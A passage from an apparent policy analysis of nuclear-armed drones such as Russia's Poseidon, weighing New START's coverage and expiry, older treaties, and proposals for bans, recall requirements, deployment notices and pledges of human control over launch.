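| Go to a fixed harbor and explode on arrival | Kept, if use begins at launch | Probably kept, as with a cruise missile |
| Wait offshore and attack only on a new order | Kept | Kept, if the officer has reliable information about the drone |
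| Attack at a set time unless recalled | Disputable | Doubtful, because nobody confirms the attack |
| Search for a warship and choose which one to attack | Disputable | Probably broken |
| Attack if its sensors detect a nuclear explosion | Broken | Broken |

A government could defend even the last arrangement by saying that a person had decided in advance what the drone should do. But that defense would also excuse every automated launch system, leaving the pledges almost meaningless.

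The instruction to attack unless recalled would help a blackmailer most, and is also one of the hardest to classify. Russia could say that its president had ordered the attack and might still cancel it, which sounds like more human control than anyone has over a missile in flight. Its opponents could answer that a broken radio would be enough to cause a nuclear strike. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* describes a loose consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. That consensus doesn't resolve the dispute, because the launch is over once the drone leaves its submarine.

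### What New START counted

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, came into force in February 2011. The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allowed each country a combined total of 700 deployed land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, with 1,550 warheads on them. It also limited each country to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

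Poseidon is launched from a submarine and Burevestnik could fly between continents, but neither is a ballistic missile or a bomber, so RUSI's *New START Expiry* places both entirely outside the treaty. If Russia had deployed the 30 Poseidons that Norman Polmar expects, each with one warhead, it could have had about 2% more deployed warheads than the treaty's limit of 1,550 without breaking any rule. The excess would have been small, but it would have set a precedent for adding uncounted weapons.

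Article V of the treaty allowed for new inventions by giving either side the right to raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission. Mark Melamed and Lynn Rusten, in a 2019 companion paper to Hruby's technical review, considered both weapons suitable for that procedure. But it only gave a right to start a discussion, and any limit would have needed Russia's consent. According to a Carnegie Endowment study, the procedure's effectiveness was limited.

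Russia accepted that New START covered the Sarmat missile and the Avangard glider, and American inspectors examined Avangard at its base, according to the Luxembourg Forum's *Who wants a nuclear apocalypse today?* Russian diplomats considered Poseidon and Burevestnik a separate matter for wider talks on strategic stability. Officials in Trump's first administration cited Russia's new weapons as one reason they were reluctant to extend the treaty. Melamed and Rusten replied that letting it lapse would end the limits on Sarmat and Avangard without restricting Poseidon. Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years in 2021, and Russia was still testing Poseidon when the extension ran out.

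Trezza (2025), writing for the NATO Defense College Foundation, concluded that testing Burevestnik did not violate the treaty. But he thought the announcement damaged the credibility of Putin's offer, made at almost the same time, to keep observing the treaty's limits after it expired.

### Since the treaty ended

New START had already lost most of its value as a source of information. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits, as PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* recounts. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for one year after the treaty expired. Re: Russia (2025) notes that the offer did not include resuming inspections or data exchanges, and that Putin also wanted the United States to stop developing strategic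 missile defenses.

Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded "like a good idea", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but his government did not answer it before New START expired on February 5, 2026. The expiration left both countries without legally binding limits on their long-range weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump said he wanted nuclear experts to work on a better treaty. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said both sides had agreed to act responsibly and saw the need to start negotiating as soon as possible, RFE/RL reported.

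Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, said in an interview that the administration had no clear concept for the multilateral arms control it wanted, which would somehow include China (Zubenko, 2026, *A New Strategic Reality*). In a July speech, he still listed the treaty among the lost safeguards (Arms Control Association, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). No replacement has come into force.

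Russia can build as many Poseidons as it likes, as it could under New START. The treaty's end matters mainly because it removed the commission in which American officials had a right to ask about the weapon. It also removed the inspection system that would have been the obvious starting point for verifying any limit on Poseidon.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which obliges its members to pursue disarmament, has not filled the gap. Its 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), the third in a row to do so. The NPT doesn't restrict what kinds of weapon the recognized nuclear states may build, so even a successful conference would probably not have restricted Poseidon. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003.

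An older promise connected with the NPT matters more to a weak state facing blackmail. In 1995 Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty, unless such a state attacked Russia or its allies together with a nuclear-armed state. The neighbor in the island example would lose that protection if Russia claimed that the neighbor and its ally had attacked first. China's promise has no such exception, and it covers threats as well as use. Both promises would apply to drones as much as to missiles, because they restrict which states may be attacked with nuclear weapons, whatever the delivery system.

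### Older agreements that might apply

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from shore. Russia is a party to it, but North Korea is not. Skif is a reported version of Poseidon that would wait in a container on the seabed. If it exists, Russia would appear to clearly violate the treaty by placing one in the middle of the Atlantic. A Poseidon that rests on the bottom between stages of its journey is harder to judge. When the United States ratified the treaty, it took the view that a vehicle able to navigate above the seabed could rest on the bottom like any submarine. By that interpretation, a resting Poseidon might be legal if it could still navigate.

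Moscow and Washington signed another agreement in 1971 that fits the case of a runaway drone well. It requires each to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. The agreement applies to any nuclear weapon, so it covers Russia's Poseidon drone whether or not Poseidon counts as a missile. But Russia could not disable or destroy the drone if it had lost contact with it, and it might not know there was an incident to report.

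### Banning uncrewed delivery

Few proposals address nuclear drones directly. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Such a treaty might not cover Poseidon at all, because the drone may contain no AI.

A ban on all uncrewed nuclear delivery would be too broad, because it would include every missile. Negotiators would need a narrower category, such as uncrewed vehicles powered by nuclear reactors. Melamed and Rusten asked whether some of the new weapons were destabilizing enough, or dangerous enough in an accident, to justify a ban. A ban on reactor-powered vehicles would prevent another accident like the one at Nyonoksa, as well as the loss of a Poseidon. It would not cover North Korea's Haeil, which probably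 runs on batteries.

Outsiders could verify parts of such a ban. New START required each side to exhibit new types of weapon and allowed inspectors to count warheads at submarine bases. Inspectors could measure the launch tubes on Khabarovsk, and satellites could watch for the support ships needed to test a seagoing reactor. Belgorod would be harder to check because it also carries a minisubmarine and other craft that a ban would allow. Finding finished drones stored in a shed would be harder still. Inspectors could not verify a ban in North Korea, which has admitted no international nuclear inspectors since 2009.

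Russia would be the first to object to a ban, because it would give up two weapons while the United States, which has no equivalent, would give up none. Putin tied his 2025 offer to limits on American missile defenses, so he would probably ask for the same in return. Trump is unlikely to trade Golden Dome for a drone that adds so little to Russia's arsenal. Washington might also resist a broader ban that could prevent the B-21 bomber from flying nuclear missions without a crew.

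### Requiring that a drone can be recalled

Requiring every nuclear drone to be able to receive an order to stop would reduce the chance of an attack its owner no longer wants. The owner could still launch the drone and use it to make threats.

A treaty that made recall more reliable would also make the threat work better. In the crisis over the island, an ally that believed an order to stop had only a 50% chance of reaching the drone could cut its risk of a strike only from 54% to 50% by complying. If a treaty raised the chance of a successful recall to 95%, the ally's risk would fall to 5% if it complied and about 12.6% if it defied the threat. It would be much safer either way, but complying would now lower its risk by 7.6 percentage points instead of 4. With the harbor worth 200, that reduction is worth about 15, more than the 10 at which the ally values its promise, so the ally should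 now give in.

Cutting the risk of a strike by more than 40 points may justify an extra 3.6 points of coercive pressure. But a government worried mainly about blackmail could reasonably oppose the rule because of that added pressure.

A pledge that Poseidon can be recalled after launch would be close to impossible to verify. Russia could call back an unarmed Poseidon while foreign ships watched, then load different software the next day. It would not show inspectors the codes or the receiver, because they might learn how to send a false order. Similar fears have kept the United States from fitting its deployed long-range missiles with the destruct mechanisms it uses on test flights. Russian commanders would also object that a retaliatory weapon has to work after an attack has destroyed their transmitters.

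### Announcing deployments

Article VIII of New START would have suited drones had the treaty covered them. A country whose actions might look ambiguous could give advance information about deployments or increased readiness, so that the other side did not misread its actions. A 1988 agreement still requires the United States and Russia to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, but it does not cover drones.

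If Russia gave notice that Belgorod was leaving port to inspect a cable, an American captain following it would be less likely to mistake the release of a minisubmarine for an attack. Notification would not prevent blackmail, since a blackmailer wants everyone to know that the drone is at sea. Satellites could confirm that the submarine had left, but not what it released afterwards. Both navies would resist giving positions, because their missile submarines survive by hiding and they habitually keep the positions of their other submarines secret too.

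A promise to keep armed drones aboard their submarines or in declared stores on land unless war had begun would require less information and prevent more. New START similarly allowed launchers for land-based missiles only at listed kinds of site, and launchers for submarine missiles only on ballistic missile submarines. The promise would keep armed drones from waiting for weeks off a foreign coast, when their communication and navigation are most likely to fail. Nobody could routinely verify it, because the sea hides a drone's radiation, but a single armed Poseidon found off Scotland or Georgia would prove a violation.

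Such a rule should also be easier for Moscow to accept than a ban. If Poseidon is a weapon for use after a nuclear exchange, as Russian analysts say, Russia does not need to send it out in peacetime. A refusal would suggest that the Russian navy wants the option of keeping the drones waiting offshore. Russia might still object that its drones would be easy to destroy in port, and the objection has some merit because only one submarine able to carry them is in service.

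### Declarations against automated launch

Governments could promise that no computer will order a nuclear launch. The UN resolution already urges something close to this. An American bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal money for nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

A declaration would make it harder to threaten automated retaliation of the kind Schwartz and Horowitz studied. A Russian president who had publicly renounced such a system would have to admit breaking his word before he could threaten NATO with one. The declaration would also remove a reason for rivals to build their own. But a secret program would be very hard to detect. A country would have as much trouble proving to an enemy that it had no automated system as proving that it had one, and switching between human and automatic control might require changing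 only a few lines of software.

Russia has kept Perimeter's present capabilities secret, and it may prefer that its enemies imagine something worse than the truth. France, Britain and the United States have not announced any wish to automate a launch, but their votes in 2025 show that they will oppose texts they think treat AI in command systems only as a danger. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI integral to his command's work, especially for analyzing large amounts of data. A declaration limited to the launch decision would not restrict that work, so it should attract more support from nuclear-armed states than the UN resolution did.

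A pledge of human control over launch would not restrict nuclear drones unless governments added a sentence about what happens after launch. They could promise that no drone would carry out a nuclear attack unless a person had confirmed the order within, say, the previous 12 hours. That would rule out an attack set to go ahead unless recalled, whatever the owner had promised about launch. It would also require a drone to surface or trail an antenna at predictable intervals, which gives the Russian navy a good reason to refuse.
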